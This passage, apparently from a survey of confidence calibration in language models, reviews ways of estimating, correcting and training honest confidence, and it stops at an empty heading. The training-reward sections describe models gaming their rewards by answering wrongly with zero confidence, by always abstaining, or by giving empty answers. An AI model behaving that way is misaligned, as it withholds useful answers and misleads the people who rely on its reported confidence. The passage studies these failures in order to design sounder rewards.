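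More reasoning doesn't always improve calibration. *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (2025) asked Gemini 2.5 Flash to predict how confident experts had been in various statements, and varied how many tokens it could use for thinking. "Overconfident" here means more confident than the experts. On statements from climate reports, the model's overconfidence rose from 6 to 21 percentage points as the limit went from 0 to 384 tokens. On cancer-risk assessments, it rose from 16 to 36 points by 320 tokens. A model that becomes more certain as it reasons may do badly on this task without being any worse at judging its own factual answers.

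*Thinking Out Loud* (2025) found that both accuracy and stated confidence tend to fall as chains of reasoning get longer, probably because models write more on questions they find hard. Past 10,000 tokens, ECE rose modestly in small models, whose confidence didn't fall enough to match their accuracy. In DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model, confidence dropped further and ECE stayed lower. ConfidenceBench also gives reason to doubt that more reasoning always helps, since GPT-5's Brier score improved from low to standard effort but not from standard to high.

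The effect of reasoning on calibration also depends on how confidence is measured. When Nakkiran and colleagues measured it by agreement among samples, they found that reasoning made base models underconfident on maths, and so worse calibrated. On grade-school problems, the most common answer was almost always right, but many individual attempts gave a different one. Their theory predicts that calibration can fail here, because calibration requires a model to have a good estimate of its likely answers before it starts writing, and on a hard problem the model works out the answer only as it reasons.

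A model that states its confidence more accurately doesn't necessarily get better at deciding when to decline to answer. Nguyen and colleagues cite AbstentionBench, a 2025 test that uses unanswerable questions, as part of the evidence that neither larger models nor longer reasoning reliably solves this problem.

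## Estimating confidence from a finished model

Someone who can't retrain a model can still estimate how likely its answers are to be correct. Some methods need only the model's replies, while others need its token probabilities or activations.

### The probability of the answer

The cheapest estimate uses numbers that the model computes anyway. The product of the answer's token probabilities gets smaller as the answer gets longer, so many researchers use the geometric mean per token instead:

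exp[(1/L) Σ_t log p_t]

Here L is the number of tokens and p_t is the probability of token t. For "Tim Cook", whose token probabilities multiply to 0.89, the mean is 0.94. But the survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) notes that the mean is also biased by length. If a model gives a name a probability of 0.35 in a ten-token sentence whose other tokens are almost certain, the mean is 0.90.

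These scores can still help separate correct answers from incorrect ones. *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness* (Plaut et al., 2025) found that a small set of multiple-choice questions with known answers was enough to choose a useful score below which a model should abstain. In Kumaran's tests, answer probability ranked answers better than stated confidence for every model that doesn't reason at length. For reasoning models, stated confidence did better in four of seven comparisons, probably because their uncertainty is spread over the whole chain of reasoning and little of it shows in the probabilities of the final answer's tokens.

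Answer probability also penalizes a true claim for using rare words. Srey, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Truth in Contrast*, try to remove this effect by having the model score the same claim twice, once after an introduction that describes factual statements and once after one that describes non-factual statements. If q₁ and q₀ are the claim's probabilities in the two cases, the evidence for the claim is

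E = log q₁ − log q₀

and the confidence is

1 / (1 + exp(−(E + α)))

where α is the logarithm of the odds that a claim is true before anyone looks at it. In practice the researchers average the log probabilities per token and over five pairs of introductions. Suppose the averages are −2.1 and −2.5. E is then 0.4, and if true and false claims are equally common, α is 0 and the confidence is 0.60. A rare word lowers both probabilities, so much of its effect cancels. If the errors in the two log probabilities have the same mean, a standard deviation of s and a correlation of ρ, and α is right, the root-mean-square calibration error is at most s√(1 − ρ)/(2√2).

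They tested base and instruction-tuned versions of twelve models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, on 48,680 true and false statements in eight languages. The method had the lowest average ECE, 0.115. Its AUROC of 0.689 was about the same as the 0.694 of the closest competing method, which asks the model directly whether the claim is true. The average ECE overstates the method's advantage, though, because plain answer probability had a lower ECE in six of the eight languages. The advantage came from Hindi and Thai, where the method separated true from false claims poorly and its Brier score was close to the 0.25 that a constant confidence of 0.5 would get.

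The method also needs a good guess at α, which reflects the assumed share of true statements. Half the test statements were true at first, matching the assumption behind α = 0. Srey and colleagues then varied the share of false statements from 10% to 90%. At the extreme, ECE rose to 0.4 with α still at 0 but could fall to 0.04 with the correct α. Someone checking a chatbot's claims on an unfamiliar subject rarely knows what share of them is true.

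### Asking the model

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic introduced P(True), the probability a model gives to "True" when asked whether its own answer is true or false. Some versions divide this by the combined probability of "True" and "False", so 0.60 for "True" and 0.15 for "False" give 0.80. The method requires token probabilities and one short extra call to the model. Kadavath and colleagues found that large models did well at judging their own answers this way, and did better when the prompt also listed other answers sampled from the same model.

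Stated confidence can be read from a model's text output alone. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) trained GPT-3 to write its confidence beside its answers to arithmetic problems. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) found that chat models could state their confidence without special training, and that it was often better calibrated than their token probabilities. Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2024) got less encouraging results on a wider range of tests. Most of the stated numbers fell between 80% and 100%, and no way of asking for confidence was best on every test.

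More elaborate prompts haven't helped reasoning models much either. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (Del, Kängsepp and colleagues, 2026) compared six ways of getting a confidence score from three open models. Some prompts told the model to check its reasoning or reflect on its certainty, while others had it read its finished reasoning in a separate pass. A different method came first in each of maths, science and humanities, usually by a small margin. Having the model judge its reasoning by the hedging words in it was the worst method in all three subjects.

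Small changes in a prompt's wording can move a model's stated confidence across a threshold. Meyer and colleagues asked DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 how confident they were in fixed answers to 99 trivia questions, then asked again with a paraphrased prompt and with a prompt asking for the probability that the answer was wrong. Changing the prompt moved confidence across a threshold of 0.8 for between 4% and 9% of answers.

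With access to token probabilities, one can also recover more than the single number the model writes. Wang, Luo and colleagues have the model begin a confidence with "0." and then read the probabilities of the ten digits that could come next. If P(d) is the probability of digit d, the confidence is

c = Σ_d P(d) × (d/10 + 0.05)

Adding 0.05 puts each digit at the middle of its range, so "9" counts as 0.95. A model that gives 60% to "9", 30% to "8" and 10% to "5" would normally write 0.9, but its expected confidence is 0.88. Using the expected value gives a finer scale and avoids ties, which matters when most answers would otherwise get the same figure.

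### Agreement among repeated samples

Confidence can be estimated by sampling a model's answer several times and measuring how often the samples agree. If six of ten samples name the same year, that year gets a confidence of 0.6. This works with closed models, but it multiplies the computation needed for each answer, and a reasoning model has to write a full chain of reasoning for every sample.

Matching can be difficult when answers are sentences. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) proposed grouping answers by two-way entailment: two answers share a meaning if a second model judges that each implies the other. "It opened in 1994" and "The year was 1994" belong together. "It opened in the 1990s" doesn't join them, because 1994 implies the 1990s but not the reverse. They then computed the entropy over meanings, known as semantic entropy:

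H = −Σ_m p_m ln p_m

where p_m is the share of probability that goes to meaning m. Without token probabilities, the share of samples can stand in for it. Suppose ten answers to a question about a shop's opening date fall into three meanings, with six for 1994, three for 1997 and one for 2001. Then

H = −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1)
= 0.306 + 0.361 + 0.230
≈ 0.90 nats

Entropy calculated with natural logarithms is measured in nats. It would be 2.30 nats if all ten answers had different meanings and 0 if they all had the same meaning.

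Entropy gives one value for the whole question, so the 0.90 applies equally to 1994, 1997 and 2001, whereas their agreement scores are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The two measures can rank questions differently by difficulty. An even split between two years has an entropy of 0.69, lower than the 0.90 above, but each year has an agreement score of only 0.5, compared with 0.6 for 1994. Entropy also isn't a probability, so anyone who wants a calibrated number has to fit a conversion from entropy to probability on questions with known answers.

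Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues brought the method to wide attention in *Nature* in 2024 as a detector of "confabulations", their term for false answers that vary arbitrarily from one sample to the next. They didn't claim that it catches mistakes a model makes consistently. If all ten samples name the same wrong boxer as the winner of a fight, p₁ = 1 and

H = −1 × ln 1 = 0

which is the lowest possible uncertainty. Sampling again won't help if the weights strongly favour the mistake. In the trivia test by Meyer and colleagues, three extra samples all repeated four of DeepSeek's nine wrong answers and two of Sonnet's eight. An outdated fact can produce the same unanimity.

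### When several answers are right

Agreement can also underestimate the chance that an answer is correct when a question has several correct answers. Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers*, give an example in which a model is asked 20 times to name an over-the-counter headache drug. It answers correctly 18 times, naming ibuprofen 12 times and acetaminophen 6 times. Agreement therefore gives acetaminophen a confidence of only 0.3, even though it is a correct answer.

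The MACE test has 12,000 questions with one, two, four or six correct answers. The questions follow templates, such as naming one person who received a certain award within a range of years, so the number of correct answers can vary while the topic stays the same. For Llama 3.1 70B, accuracy rose from 48.0% with one correct answer to 61.7% with six, because the questions became easier. Average confidence, estimated from agreement among the model's answers, fell from 51.3% to 35.9%. This drop was almost three times as large as the 8B version's, presumably because the larger model can produce more of the correct answers and alternates among them.

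Their remedy is to add up the token-based probabilities of all the sampled responses instead of looking for the most popular one. On a mixture of all four question types, this slightly raised AUROC, from 0.753 for agreement to 0.767. However, the sum doesn't distinguish several correct answers from several competing ones. A model that gives two possible birthdays a probability of 0.5 each would get a total of 1, although at most one can be right. The researchers used AUROC as their measure, which shows how well the sum ranks answers but not whether it is calibrated.

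### Which signal works best

MACE allows a direct comparison on its single-answer questions, of which Llama 3.1 70B got 48% right:

| Signal | Average confidence | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Answer probability, per token | 78% | 0.81 |
| Agreement among samples | 51% | 0.80 |
| Semantic entropy, converted to a confidence | 61% | 0.79 |
| P(True) | 79% | 0.73 |
| Stated confidence, asked for afterwards | 64% | 0.67 |
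| Stated confidence, given with the answer | 95% | 0.58 |

For Llama 3.1, agreement looks like the best choice, since it ranks answers well and its average is close to the model's accuracy. But Llama 3.1 dates from 2024, and with newer models, the confidence stated with an answer can work better than agreement. Meyer and colleagues found that stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.956 for DeepSeek Flash and 0.937 for Claude Sonnet 5, compared with 0.765 and 0.790 for agreement. Stated confidence was also well calibrated, with an ECE of 0.029 for DeepSeek and 0.048 for Sonnet.

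Those results rest on only 17 errors in total. Easy trivia may also favour stated confidence over agreement among samples, because the few mistakes that remain are often ones a model repeats. Agreement among three samples is also a coarse measure, with only four possible values. The researchers corrected the answer key by hand but checked only the answers it had marked wrong, so they would have missed any wrong answer it had accepted.

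Del and colleagues provide better evidence that the order depends on the kind of model. They took ten samples per question on 17 sets of maths, science and humanities questions, most of them multiple-choice. The last column below is the plain average of the two signals:

| Subject and number of samples | Stated confidence | Agreement | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, 2 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Maths, 8 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
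| Science, 2 | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| Science, 8 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.82 |
| Humanities, 2 | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.75 |
| Humanities, 8 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.77 |

The figures are AUROCs. Combining agreement and stated confidence over two samples beats using either signal alone over eight, which is useful when each sample takes a lot of compute. With two samples, agreement can only be 0.5 or 1, so many answers tie and stated confidence can break the ties. The weights make little difference as long as neither is zero.

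Del and colleagues conclude that agreement doesn't overtake stated confidence with up to eight samples, which is true on average but not in every subject. On law questions, agreement reached 0.67 with eight samples, while stated confidence reached only 0.59. Agreement was also ahead on competition maths. Combining the two doesn't always help either. In the trivia test, averaging them improved most of DeepSeek's scores and worsened most of Sonnet's, but the differences were too small to separate from chance. Del and colleagues tested three mid-sized models, with 8 to 30 billion parameters, so anyone using a different model should test both signals on it first.

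### Reading the activations

A probe like the one Miao and Ungar trained to predict accuracy doesn't require repeated sampling, because it needs the activations from only one run of the model. Another kind of probe learns to predict the semantic entropy that repeated samples would have had. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) estimates that sampling methods take about ten times as much computation as a single answer.

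A probe trained to predict semantic entropy misses the same errors that semantic entropy misses, because its training target is 0 whenever the samples agree on a false answer. A probe trained on correctness could in principle learn to recognise these errors. However, probes learn from particular questions, and *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* cites earlier work in which probes with fixed weights generalised poorly to other questions. The paper trains the model to state the probe's estimate, which removes the need for a probe when the model is used but requires changing the model.

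### Showing the model some alternatives

People become less overconfident when they consider why they might be wrong. *Mind the Confidence Gap* (Chhikara, 2025) tested a similar idea on nine models. Each model answered factual questions first without options and then by choosing between the correct answer and three plausible wrong ones written by GPT-4o mini. On SimpleQA, adding the options raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 35.1% to 73.4% and lowered its expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.450 to 0.037.

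Most of that improvement probably comes from putting the correct answer in the prompt. GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy on the same questions rose from 20.4% to 65.4%, and its ECE fell from 0.612 to 0.165. If the model was overconfident at every level, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its ECE, which is about 82% in both cases. It seems to have become more accurate but no less confident. On the easier TriviaQA questions, where GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo were already right about 90% of the time, adding answer options made their calibration slightly worse.

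Someone who doesn't know the answer can't list it as an option, but can show the model other answers it has sampled. MACE includes this fairer test. When the P(True) prompt also listed other sampled answers, Llama 3.1 70B's AUROC on single-answer questions rose from 0.73 to 0.76, but its average confidence rose from 79% to 88%, when it should have been near 48%. Listing them lowered AUROC from 0.68 to 0.63 when P(True) was estimated by sampling verdicts instead of reading probabilities. According to *Self-Ensemble*, models given many options are underconfident when right and overconfident when wrong.

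### Correcting the numbers afterwards

If a signal ranks answers well but its numbers are too high, one can adjust the numbers without touching the model. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues popularised temperature scaling for neural networks in 2017. It divides every score by a constant T before the softmax:

p_i = exp(z_i/T) / Σ_j exp(z_j/T)

A temperature T above 1 makes the probabilities more even, and a T below 1 makes them more concentrated. T is set to the value that gives the lowest log loss on a set of questions with known answers, then kept the same for new questions. Applying it to new questions takes almost no extra computation.

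When each answer has only a single confidence q, the same idea applies to its log-odds:

q′ = σ( ln(q/(1 − q)) / T )

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)). With T = 2, a confidence of 0.99 becomes 0.91, 0.95 becomes 0.81 and 0.90 becomes 0.75. A higher q always gives a higher q′, so the order of the answers stays the same, and so do AUROC and the risk-coverage curve. If a wrong answer had more confidence than a right one before the correction, it still does.

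The first formula can change how different questions rank by confidence, because it uses the scores of all the options. Suppose one question has two options with probabilities of 0.60 and 0.40, and another has ten options, one with 0.64 and nine with 0.04 each. The second question's top answer has the higher confidence. At T = 2, its confidence drops to 0.31, while that of the first question's top answer drops only to 0.55.

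A single temperature T can't fix every error, because it leaves a confidence of 0.5 unchanged and can't move any other confidence across 0.5. When GPT-4o answered SimpleQA questions freely, its average confidence was around 80% but it was right 35% of the time, so no temperature would be enough. Platt scaling, a related method, can also add a constant to the log-odds. A constant of about −2 would lower 0.80 to 0.35, but it would also lower a confidence of 0.95 on TriviaQA to 0.72, even though GPT-4o was right 90% of the time there. Because of the hard-easy effect, a correction fitted on hard questions will be wrong for easy ones. According to Chhikara, Jiang and colleagues found in 2021 that temperature scaling often fails to match confidence to accuracy on factual questions.

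Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed, gives a set of possible answers instead of adjusting a confidence score. Suppose someone wants the set to contain the right answer at least 90% of the time and has 99 questions with known answers. For each question, they compute 1 minus the probability the model gave to the right answer, then sort the results and take the 90th smallest. If that value is 0.85, the set for a new question includes every answer with a probability of at least 0.15. For the shop with samples split 6, 3 and 1, the set would contain 1994 and 1997.

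The 90% guarantee holds even if the model's probabilities are badly calibrated, though a poor model will produce large sets. It requires the new question to be exchangeable with the 99 others, meaning that their order carries no information, as when all 100 are drawn at random from the same source. The guarantee is also an average. If easy and hard questions are equally common, sets that contain the right answer for every easy question and for 80% of the hard ones satisfy it. With open-ended questions, the right answer may not be among the model's samples. If it is missing for more than about a tenth of the questions, no cut-off on those samples can reach 90%.

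### What people make of expressed confidence

A well-calibrated estimate is of little use if readers never see it or misread it. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025) showed people questions with a model's answer and explanation, and asked how likely the answer was to be correct. Given the model's ordinary explanations, people overestimated its accuracy. The model's token probabilities also separated right answers from wrong ones better than people did. Longer explanations made people more confident, even though the answers were no more accurate. When the wording of the explanations matched the model's internal confidence, people's estimates became better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

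The wording of a hedge also affects how much people rely on an answer. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) had 404 people answer medical questions with help from a fictional AI search engine. When the engine's replies began with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with it less often and got more questions right. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but" had a weaker effect that wasn't statistically significant. A hedge helps only if it appears mostly on wrong answers, since people who distrust a correct answer may replace it with a wrong one. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) found that people relied heavily on a model's plain statements as well as on answers it had marked as certain.

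Showing people a model's confidence seems to affect their trust in it without necessarily improving their decisions. In a 2020 experiment by Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, people predicted strangers' incomes with the help of a conventional machine-learning model. Seeing the model's confidence led them to rely on it more when it was likely to be right, but their final predictions were no more accurate overall, perhaps because they knew little that the model didn't.

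A language model's confidences may also be too close together for a reader to use. Meyer and colleagues had DeepSeek Flash write 100 claims about well-known people, with a confidence for each. The subjects' Wikipedia articles could settle 88 of them. The claims that the articles supported averaged 92% confidence, and the five that they contradicted averaged 83%. The confidences still ranked the claims well (AUROC 0.88), but someone reading a single biography wouldn't know to doubt a claim at 83% without knowing that this model's confidences are usually higher.

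## Training and grading that reward honest uncertainty

Developers who can retrain a model can reward accurate confidence during training instead of correcting the model's confidence afterwards. Damani and colleagues' method, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), does this by adding one term to the right-or-wrong reward. Several papers from 2026 extend or criticise RLCR.

### Adding the Brier score to the reward

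In RLCR, the model reasons about a question, answers it, writes a short analysis of what might be wrong, and ends with a confidence q between 0 and 1. A program then sets c to 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The reward is

R = c − (q − c)²

A correct answer given at a confidence of 0.9 scores 0.99. A wrong answer scores −0.81 at the same confidence, but only −0.01 at a confidence of 0.1.

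This seems to leave a loophole. A model that deliberately answers wrongly and states a confidence of 0 has a perfect Brier score. But if an answer has probability p of being correct, its expected Brier score is (q − p)² + p(1 − p), so the expected reward is

p − (q − p)² − p(1 − p) = p² − (q − p)²

The model's average score is highest when its stated confidence, q, equals its chance of being right, p, and that score is p². With honestly reported confidence, an answer with a 50% chance of being right therefore earns 0.25 on average, one with a 60% chance earns 0.36, and a deliberate error earns 0. The model always does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

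Log loss is also a proper scoring rule, but it doesn't have this property. With log loss in place of the Brier score, a calibrated answer earns an average of

p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

At p = 0.5 this is about −0.19, while an answer certain to be wrong, given with a confidence of 0, earns 0. An honest attempt beats a deliberate error only if its chance of being right is above about 65%. A larger reward for correctness doesn't fully solve the problem. Damani and colleagues prove that a correctness reward of λ is large enough only if

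S(p, 1) − S(p, 0) ≤ λ for every p

where S(p, 1) is the loss on a correct answer with confidence p, and S(p, 0) is the loss on a wrong one. For the Brier score the difference is 1 − 2p, which never exceeds 1. For log loss it is ln((1 − p)/p), which has no upper limit as p approaches 0.

They tested this with a guessing game. The model saw up to five draws from an unknown distribution over five options and had to predict the next draw, or reply "−1" with a confidence of 0 if it was really unsure. The model trained with log loss replied "−1" almost every time, which gave it an accuracy of 0% and a perfect expected calibration error (ECE). The model trained with the Brier score was right 34% of the time, with an ECE of 0.02. On ordinary questions, however, the log-loss version did not collapse in this way, and its accuracy and calibration were nearly the same as the Brier version's.

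Dropping the correctness term altogether was worse. With −(q − c)² as the only reward, a calibrated answer that has probability p of being correct earns an expected reward of −p(1 − p), which is highest at both p = 0 and p = 1. A model trained this way soon produced empty or trivial answers with a confidence of 0.

### What RLCR achieved

The main experiment trained the base version of Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from two paragraphs. Each question came with eight paragraphs. The researchers had removed one of the two needed paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third, so the model often had good reason to be unsure. They tested it on HotpotQA questions with both needed paragraphs present and on six other sets covering trivia, science, maths and common sense.

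| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | Accuracy on other sets | ECE on other sets | AUROC on other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Right-or-wrong reward, with a second model trained to judge its answers | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

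RLCR lowered accuracy on HotpotQA by less than one percentage point, which is within the margin of error. Ordinary reinforcement learning improved calibration on HotpotQA, mostly because the model got more answers right, but worsened it on the other datasets. RLCR roughly halved the base model's expected calibration error on those datasets.

An ECE of 0.21 is still large, and it averages over sets where RLCR was overconfident and sets where it was underconfident. Two of the six sets, TriviaQA and SimpleQA, test pure recall. RLCR did well on TriviaQA, with an ECE of 0.06 against 0.38 for ordinary training. On SimpleQA it was right only 12% of the time and had an ECE of 0.34. Its Brier score there was 0.24, worse than the score of about 0.11 it would have got by giving every answer a confidence of 12%. On CommonsenseQA it was right 91% of the time, but its ECE was 0.30. The ordinary model's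 ECE was 0.09, because it gave every answer a confidence of 85% to 100% and happened to be right about that often. RLCR's confidence still changes too little with difficulty, so the hard-easy effect remains.

Most of the benefit comes from the reward rather than the written analysis. Without the analysis, the RLCR model had an ECE of 0.09 on HotpotQA and used less than half as many tokens. Asking the ordinary model to write the same kind of analysis lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34.

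Damani and colleagues also sampled several answers to the same question and added up the model's confidence in each distinct answer. If only one answer can be right, the total shouldn't exceed 1. The totals were close to 1 on HotpotQA but often higher on unfamiliar datasets, so the model could still be confident in two answers that contradict each other.

### The confidence a model starts with

RLCR helped less on a newer model, Qwen3-8B, whose ECE on HotpotQA was 0.36 after ordinary training and 0.23 after RLCR. A plausible explanation, from Wang, Luo and colleagues, is that reinforcement learning can reward only what a model writes during training, and models that have already been post-trained rarely write low confidences. When they sampled answers to maths problems from Qwen3-8B and two other small models, fewer than 5% of the responses had a confidence below 0.5, even though many of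 the answers were wrong.

To see why this slows learning, suppose a model can state one of several confidences, and states the i-th with probability π_i. If u_i is the expected reward for that confidence and J is the average reward over all of them, the training signal on the i-th score before the softmax is

π_i (u_i − J)

Suppose the model gets a question right 20% of the time. If it states a confidence of 0.95 in 99% of its responses and 0.2 in the other 1%, the training signal towards 0.2 is about 0.006. If it states each confidence half the time, the signal is about 0.14, or 25 times as strong. The signal is weaker in the first case because the model rarely states 0.2, even though 0.2 earns a much better reward in both cases.

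Their remedy, CalibSFT, adds a stage of supervised finetuning before reinforcement learning. The model answers each training question 50 times. Each response gets a target confidence halfway between the share of correct responses and its own score, which is 1 if correct and 0 if wrong. If 30 of the 50 are correct, the target is 0.8 for the correct responses and 0.3 for the wrong ones, so the average target still equals the share correct, 0.6. The researchers use equal numbers of examples for each target value, so low confidences are as common as high ones. The model learns what confidence to state from all the responses but learns reasoning only from the correct ones.

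Starting RLCR from this point lowered average ECE from 0.145 to 0.086 on eight maths sets. On eight other sets, most of them factual, average ECE fell from 0.31 to 0.18 and accuracy rose from 44.0% to 45.7%. ECE also fell with the four other training methods Wang and colleagues tried. The evidence is less clear that a narrow starting range prevents a model from learning to rank its answers. They report that AUROC did not rise during RLCR training, but their results on the maths test sets show an AUROC of 0.82 after RLCR and 0.72 for the untrained model.

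*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026) shows that training can go badly when it includes almost no examples of low confidence. Cacioli registered the plan in advance, including the results that would end the project. Gemma 3 4B answered 2,000 trivia questions ten times each, and the number of correct answers determined the confidence it was trained to state, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten. To avoid teaching false answers, Cacioli planned to train only on questions for which the model's most common answer was correct. This removed 893 questions, including nearly all those with low targets, so almost every remaining target was 95%. After supervised finetuning, AUROC had fallen from 0.554 to 0.509 and accuracy from 57.2% to 49.6%, and the registered rules required the project to stop.

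In an unplanned follow-up, Cacioli put the missing questions back. AUROC rose to 0.774, but accuracy was still about 7.5 points below its starting level. A control with the targets shuffled among the questions had an AUROC of 0.501, so practice at writing percentages can't explain the gain. The model almost always gave a confidence of either 5% or 95%, and those answers were right 22% and 77% of the time respectively. It had learned to sort its answers into two groups, but the probabilities it gave for both were badly wrong. The result comes from a single training run, and training on false answers may have contributed to the loss of accuracy.

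### Different targets for confidence

A right-or-wrong outcome is a noisy guide to confidence. If a model is right 60% of the time on a question, the outcome is 1 on some attempts and 0 on others, and the 60% emerges only over many of them. Jenane, Walha and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty*, replace the outcome with a smoother target. They sample several answers to each question, convert them into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and compute an entropy from how similar the lists are. Platt scaling turns the entropy into u_cal, an estimated probability of error. The model sees the question and a fixed answer, states its own probability of error u, and earns

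1 − max(0.05, |u − u_cal|)

so any estimate within five points of the target gets the full reward of 0.95.

On questions from TriviaQA and Natural Questions, another factual set, Qwen2.5-7B had an ECE of 0.072 after this training and 0.157 after training with a Brier reward. On grade-school maths, which neither version had been trained on, the figures were 0.03 and 0.33. But ranking did not improve. AUROC on the factual questions was 0.82, compared with 0.83 after training with the Brier reward, and the two were tied on maths.

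The Brier version in this comparison differs from the full RLCR method because the answers were fixed and only the stated uncertainty could change. The entropy target also has the same weaknesses as semantic entropy. Right and wrong answers to a question get the same target, and the model learns to be confident in mistakes that every sample repeats.

Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, keep the right-or-wrong outcome but ask for two confidences, one in the answer (c_a) and one in the reasoning (c_r). They start from the RLCR reward for c_a and subtract a penalty:

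- λ_pos (c_a − c_r)² if the answer is correct
- λ_neg c_r² if the answer is wrong

The two λs set the strength of the penalties. Lee and Lee intend this to discourage a model from being sure of an answer when it doubts the reasoning behind it. They trained three models on maths and compared the results with RLCR on six other sets, including SimpleQA and TriviaQA:

| Model | ECE, RLCR | ECE, RL-ARC | AUROC, RLCR | AUROC, RL-ARC |
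|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.22 | 0.17 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| Llama-8B, distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | 0.28 | 0.19 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

ECE improved every time, but the ranking of answers did not improve for two of the models. The formula suggests this is because the extra penalty makes the reward improper, meaning that it is highest when the answer confidence is somewhat below the true probability. For example, with both λs set to 1 and a 50% chance of being right, the best values are c_a = 0.4 and c_r = 0.2. Lowering confidence in general helps on unfamiliar questions, where these models are overconfident, even if they get no better at spotting wrong answers.

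The same experiments suggest that RLCR can reduce accuracy. On maths, the distilled Llama reached 59.5% accuracy with ordinary reinforcement learning, 56.7% with RL-ARC and 52.1% with RLCR. Damani and colleagues had found almost no difference between RLCR and ordinary reinforcement learning on maths with Qwen2.5-7B. All of these models have 8 billion parameters or fewer, so the effect on a frontier model's accuracy is unknown.

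### Rewarding "I don't know"

A developer can also leave stated confidence alone and reward abstention. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns −1 and "I don't know" earns r. Answering has an expected reward of p − (1 − p), so it is the better choice when

p > (1 + r)/2

Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, trained two small models with different values of r on multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams. Each question had four possible answers and an "I don't know" option. These are the results for Qwen-3-4B, with the threshold calculated from the formula:

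| Reward for "I don't know" | Answering pays above | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 65.4% | 27.3% | 7.3% |
| −0.5 | 25% | 60.6% | 39.3% | 0% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 60.0% | 33.3% | 6.5% |
| 0 | 50% | 55.7% | 27.0% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 48.0% | 10.3% | 41.0% |

At r = −0.5 the model never abstained, which makes sense because even a random guess among four options is right 25% of the time. Training at r = 0 reduced correct answers by about ten per hundred without reducing wrong ones. Only r = 0.3 greatly reduced errors, removing 17 wrong answers per hundred, but it also removed 17 correct ones.

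Whether that exchange is worthwhile depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. If a wrong answer loses as many points as a correct answer gains, both models score 38. If it loses three times as many, the untrained model scores −17 and the trained one scores 17. The test set had only about 100 questions, so differences of a few points mean little.

Before training, the other model, Granite-3.3-2B, was right 47% of the time when it had to choose an answer. Trained at r = 0.3, it replied "I don't know" to every question. Since 47% is below the 65% threshold, a model that can't tell which of its answers are likely to be right can do no better. On open-ended maths problems, by contrast, Granite almost never wrote "I don't know" to begin with, so reinforcement learning rarely had such a reply to reward. It began to abstain after supervised finetuning on examples with 30% of the answers replaced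 by "I don't know".

In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) use a reward that also covers long answers. Their method, binary retrieval-augmented reward (Binary RAR), collects web pages relevant to each training prompt. A second model compares the whole response with passages from those pages. The reward is 0 if this model finds any contradiction and 1 if it finds none. "I don't know" contradicts nothing, so it receives a reward of 1.

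Since an answer with probability p of being right gets an average reward of only about p, the reward by itself favours never answering. To limit this, a penalty restricts how far the model can move from its original behaviour, and the researchers stop training if its score on any test of general ability falls by more than 10%. The threshold for answering therefore depends on how long and how hard they train, and nobody sets it directly.

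The results are still better than that might suggest. On PopQA, a set of questions about entities that are often obscure, Qwen3-8B abstained on 55.2% of questions after training, and its accuracy on the ones it attempted rose from 22.3% to 40.2%. That works out at 18 correct answers per hundred questions, compared with at most 22 before. Wrong answers fell by 44 per hundred. (The abstract describes this as "44.4% fewer", but the reported averages fit only if the figure is in percentage points.)

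Training thus removed at least ten wrong answers for every correct one lost, compared with one for one in the medical test. Much of the difference comes from the questions. On PopQA the model was wrong more than three times as often as it was right, so even abstaining at random would have removed about 3.5 wrong answers for each correct one. In the medical test, random abstention would have removed only 0.4. Both models beat random abstention by broadly similar factors. When Chen and colleagues told the trained Qwen3-8B to make its best guess, it was about as accurate as before training, so training had not erased the answers it withheld.

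In long responses, Binary RAR cut the rate of false claims by 39% and left the number of correct claims almost unchanged. A reward based on the share of correct claims also reduced false claims, but it lowered the model's score on a test of general helpfulness by 23%, compared with 1% for Binary RAR. Chen and colleagues think partial credit lets a model raise its reward by changing its style.

### Telling the model what an error costs

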